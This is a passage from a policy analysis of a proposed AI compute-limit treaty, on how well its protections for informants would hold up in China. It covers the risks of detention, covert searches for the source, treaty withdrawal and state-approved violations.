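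The exemption would give the engineer's lawyer a much better defence, but the state security organs might pursue the engineer on grounds it did not cover. They could say that the report contained forbidden material, or that the engineer had met a spy as well as an inspector. They could also investigate the engineer over something unrelated, such as tax or, as in Li Hongyuan's case, a severance payment.

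Judges would have to decide whether the exemption applied, and the engineer might spend months in detention before they did. To reduce this risk, the legislature could require prosecutors to prove at the start that a report was outside the exemption, although police and prosecutors would still control the early stages of the case.

The ban on searching for the source would also be hard to enforce. An investigator could secretly check the company's access records, or managers could deny promotion to everyone who had access to the logs. The engineer might be unable to prove either.

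The exemption might not last, because the draft agreement would let a country withdraw after 12 months' notice and China's legislature could repeal the protection at any time. The treaty should therefore protect past reports permanently. If China broke that promise, other governments could complain or impose sanctions, but they could not free someone from a Chinese prison.

The exemption would be least reliable if the state had approved the breach. A government that had secretly broken the computing limit would have little reason to keep the treaty's promise to informants, especially if punishing one would help to hide the violation. The draft agreement treats retaliation as a separate breach, but other countries would first have to learn of it. The regular visits that Baker and colleagues propose could help, because inspectors might notice that an employee had stopped coming, although the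 company could tell them that the employee had resigned.
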